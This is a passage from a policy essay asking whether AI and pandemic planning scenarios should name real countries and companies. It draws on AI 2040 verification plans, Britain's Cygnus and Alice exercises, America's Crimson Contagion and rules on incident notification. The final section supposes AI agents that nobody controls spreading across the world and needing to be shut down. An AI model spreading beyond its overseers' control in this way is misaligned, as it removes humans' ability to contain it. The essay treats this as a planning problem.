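The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also uses scenarios to find faults in policies, including its own. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains the method. Someone with a proposal tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interests. If they can't, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

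The group was writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that programs better than any person. They realised while writing that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify that the other side had stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, and changed their current policy priorities to match.

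They would probably have found the same gap if they had given the countries invented names, such as Redland and Blueland. A few months earlier, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) had noted that the political feasibility of agreements between states in general can depend on whether anyone can verify them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names the United States and China, but it justifies verification by the lack of trust between the parties, which would apply to any two rivals.

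Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for technology to support agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes the same recommendation in almost the same words, so the two lists probably count as one piece of evidence.

A writer can notice the problem only if the scenario includes two parties who distrust each other, a promise one of them could break, and an order of events that shows when the technology must be ready. A version that hedges and groups the parties together, such as "major powers may wish to consider restraint", leaves out both the promise and the deadline.

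Real names matter more when a planner has to work out the details. The AI Futures Project's finished story, *AI 2040*, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would be able to destroy the other's new computing power if the deal broke down. One way to ensure this is to put new data centres in third countries, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The plan also relies on an estimate that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. A planner could not choose such sites or make such an estimate for an invented country like Redland.

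Using real names also lets critics challenge a scenario's assumptions. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a test of a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He notes that the plan's writers give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. A reader can dispute those figures by looking at how Washington and Beijing behave. A commenter on the original post made the related point that a public insult from one leader could change the other country's policy without changing its interests. Planners can't study that risk in a fictional country like Redland, because it has no real leader whose temper they could examine.

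Using invented companies seems to matter less for planning. The AI Futures Project also tested the idea of making AI companies legally liable for harm. In its example, OpenBrain suspects that its best model is dangerous but has a Chinese competitor two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change OpenBrain's decision because the competitor is so close, whatever the company is called.

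This is the group's own account of a method it promotes, and people who work on AI policy every day might have noticed the verification problem anyway. The group also warns that writers can become too attached to one detailed story, and advises them to choose policies that would work in many plausible futures. The port operator's package is such a policy.

### What pandemic exercises got wrong

Pandemic planning allows a better test, because a real pandemic arrived soon after governments rehearsed for one. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British flu exercise, according to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017). *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry, examined what came of this and other exercises.

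Hallett's first criticism was that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Cygnus exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. She pointed out that participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early on. No exercise in any of the UK's four nations tested a new disease on the scale of a pandemic, so nobody rehearsed mass testing or lockdowns.

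The scenario was not softened, since it named the disease, gave alarming numbers and concerned what Hallett agrees is still the biggest predictable danger of its kind. The planners had a specific warning about the wrong virus, much as the port operator who bought login checks had one about the wrong attacker. Protective equipment and spare hospital capacity would have helped against either virus.

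Officials had already rehearsed something closer to Covid. In February 2016, they ran Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, also a coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people, and the exercise produced 12 actions, including a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the work on quarantine.

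Officials neglected many of the lessons of Cygnus too. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 were still incomplete. The board responsible for them did not meet in the year to November 2019, partly because its staff had been moved to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett thought the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Franker wording would hardly have helped, because the Cygnus report already said that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

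Secrecy did separate damage, mostly to people outside central government. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He was speaking with hindsight, and the Cygnus report's distribution list included the local emergency partnerships that councils belong to. Care homes are a stronger example, because hospitals planned to move patients into social care during a pandemic, yet private care providers could not learn from the report that cast doubt on whether the care system would cope.

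Commercial or diplomatic pressure doesn't seem to explain the secrecy. *Annex A*, a note from the health department (DHSC), says the Cygnus report was "not originally intended for publication". A submission to ministers, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), shows that three departments and Public Health England refused every request for the report in the early months of Covid. Embarrassment is a plausible motive for those refusals. In the case of Exercise Alice, officials cited national security.

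Hallett did find something that resembles softening, but in progress reports rather than scenarios. Officials used "jargon and euphemism" to disguise, for example, tasks they had not completed, presumably to protect their own reputations. This could still be very harmful, because a minister who believes the work is nearly done has no reason to ask for more staff. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid arrived, told the inquiry that he had found the existence of the Cygnus board reassuring.

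The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and openly named China as the source of its virus. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu home from there, and 110 million Americans fell ill. The City of Chicago (2019) identified the strain as H7N9, a type of bird flu. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the exercise exposed funding shortages, confusion over who was in charge and conflicting responses by cities and states, and that the Trump administration then did little about many of the lessons.

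Naming China did nothing to solve those problems, since a hospital needs the same number of beds wherever a virus started. The report also came late. The last stage of the exercise ended in mid-August, but *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the American health department (HHS), is dated January 2020, when Covid was already spreading. Even a government that acted on it at once would have had only weeks. Federal agencies had also written a range of joint plans for major biological incidents, according to GAO's *Biodefense* (2021).

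In both countries, neglect did more harm than missing names. But two governments and one disease are a small sample, and a scenario that describes a virus is less likely to draw diplomatic complaints than one that describes a country.

### Whom to call in an AI emergency

Emergency plans need specific names more than most scenarios do. After something like the theft from Corvane, officials would need to know immediately which company to call, which of its customers were exposed and which foreign governments to tell.

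Even the first question can be hard to answer, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, nobody knew who the developer was, so an instruction to "contact the developer" would have been useless. Officials would have needed a night-time phone number for every frontier AI company. A plan can include such a list without accusing anyone, so companies and governments have little commercial or diplomatic reason to leave it out.

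Customers are a more sensitive subject, and OpenAI withheld one affected company's name from its report on the break-in. An emergency plan could still require the developer to give officials a confidential list of exposed customers within hours.

Existing rules only partly settle whom a developer must notify about an incident. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. It doesn't require the developer to warn its customers or a foreign government.

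The American government may not have settled its own role either. IFP recommends that the White House set clear roles for the agencies that deal with AI, which suggests that a company in trouble could not be sure which agency would take charge. The Institute for Security and Technology has not finished its work on when companies and governments should warn one another.

Exercises could reveal these gaps sooner if they used real companies. The institute's own crisis simulation left its AI company unnamed, so players couldn't discover that they lacked a phone number for a real one. To avoid embarrassing a real company, an organiser could keep an invented one in the story and have someone ring all the real ones during the exercise to see who answers.

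### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to write a full version, with names, for the people who must act and a softer version for everyone else. Anthropic already does something similar with its risk reports inside the company.

Deciding who must act is difficult. British officials did not make sure that care providers could use the Cygnus findings, although hospitals were relying on those providers. Corvane would face the same problem with Tellmark. Sending the full scenario only to Tellmark would leave other customers with equally weak accounts exposed, but if Corvane sent it to all of them, one would probably leak it.

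Leaks are the other main drawback. BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* covered the leak of the Cygnus report to The Guardian in May 2020, five months before Hancock (2020) published it. The government suffered the embarrassment of publication without having warned anyone in time.

Organisers can also hold an exercise in private and publish the lessons. In February 2019 senior leaders met in Munich to play through a deliberate biological attack. *A Spreading Plague* (Cameron, Katz and colleagues, 2019), published by that June, describes the gaps found in the exercise, including in working out who was responsible for the attack. Players can speak more freely in private, but readers then have to trust the organisers' account of what happened.

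Publication can also be slow. Schreijer (2026), in *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps*, described two Dutch exercises on bird flu more than two years after they took place. Separate teams of medical and social experts had disagreed about how urgent the outbreak was, and each discovered blind spots when the organisers mixed the teams. Other countries could have used that lesson in 2024. The organisers set the outbreak in the Netherlands, a simple way to use a real country without offending a foreign one.

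Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six months, a plan naming the body that will carry out each step. The second deadline matters more, given what happened to Alice's 12 actions. She allows an exception for national security, the reason officials gave for keeping Alice secret, so a cautious department could still withhold a lot.

Britain's latest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, will show how well this works. According to a statement on the UK Parliament website, the exercise used a virus from a fictional island. This should do little harm, because the virus's behaviour matters more to planners than its origin. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the UK government promises the full report in winter 2026, long after the main phases, though it had also planned a recovery phase for 2026.

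Marked redactions take less work, since an author only has to show where the cuts are. The public version of the Cygnus report redacts the name of the official who signed its introduction, which no planner needs. But if the missing words describe the route into Corvane, Tellmark learns from the mark that there is a problem but not what to fix. The mark may also show a thief where to look.

Outside reviewers can judge whether a cut matters, as METR did for Anthropic's pilot report. Outside review is also the only one of these remedies that deals directly with a wrong scenario. Hallett wants "red teams" of experts from outside government to challenge the planning of exercises and ask "what if" questions. A good red team might have asked in 2016 what would happen if the virus was not flu.

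Reviewers need time and access to secrets, and they are much less useful if the organisation under review chooses all the questions. Peter Horby, who chaired a British committee on new respiratory viruses, told the inquiry that the health department had not encouraged his committee to look beyond its assigned tasks. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, suggested that advisers spend about a fifth of their time on matters the government has not asked about. OpenAI's outside investigators were not free to look into matters they had not been asked about.

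### Plans that need a rival's help

Some plans require cooperation from a country that other plans treat as an enemy. If AI agents that nobody controlled spread around the world, American officials would need China to shut down infected computers on its territory. Chinese officials would be unlikely to attend a joint exercise for this if it opened with Chinese spies stealing from an American company.

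A softer scenario is little worse for planning in that case. The two sides could practise recognising the agents, exchanging evidence and isolating data centres without deciding who had released the agents. Each government could keep a separate plan for theft that names the other government. *AI 2040* names both governments but has them act as partners, which shows that tact doesn't always require removing names.

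There is less evidence that soft wording persuades rival countries to take part. China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, but nobody has shown that it would have left if the section on cyberattacks had named China. The United States declined to back the same report. Whatever the text says, rivals may take part because they want the information, or stay away because they dislike international agreements.

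Joint exercises that use only scenarios that avoid offending either government also carry a risk. In a real emergency, American officials might suspect for the first few days that China had released the agents. If the two governments had practised only scenarios in which neither suspected the other, they would not know whether anyone would answer the hotline while one was accusing the other.
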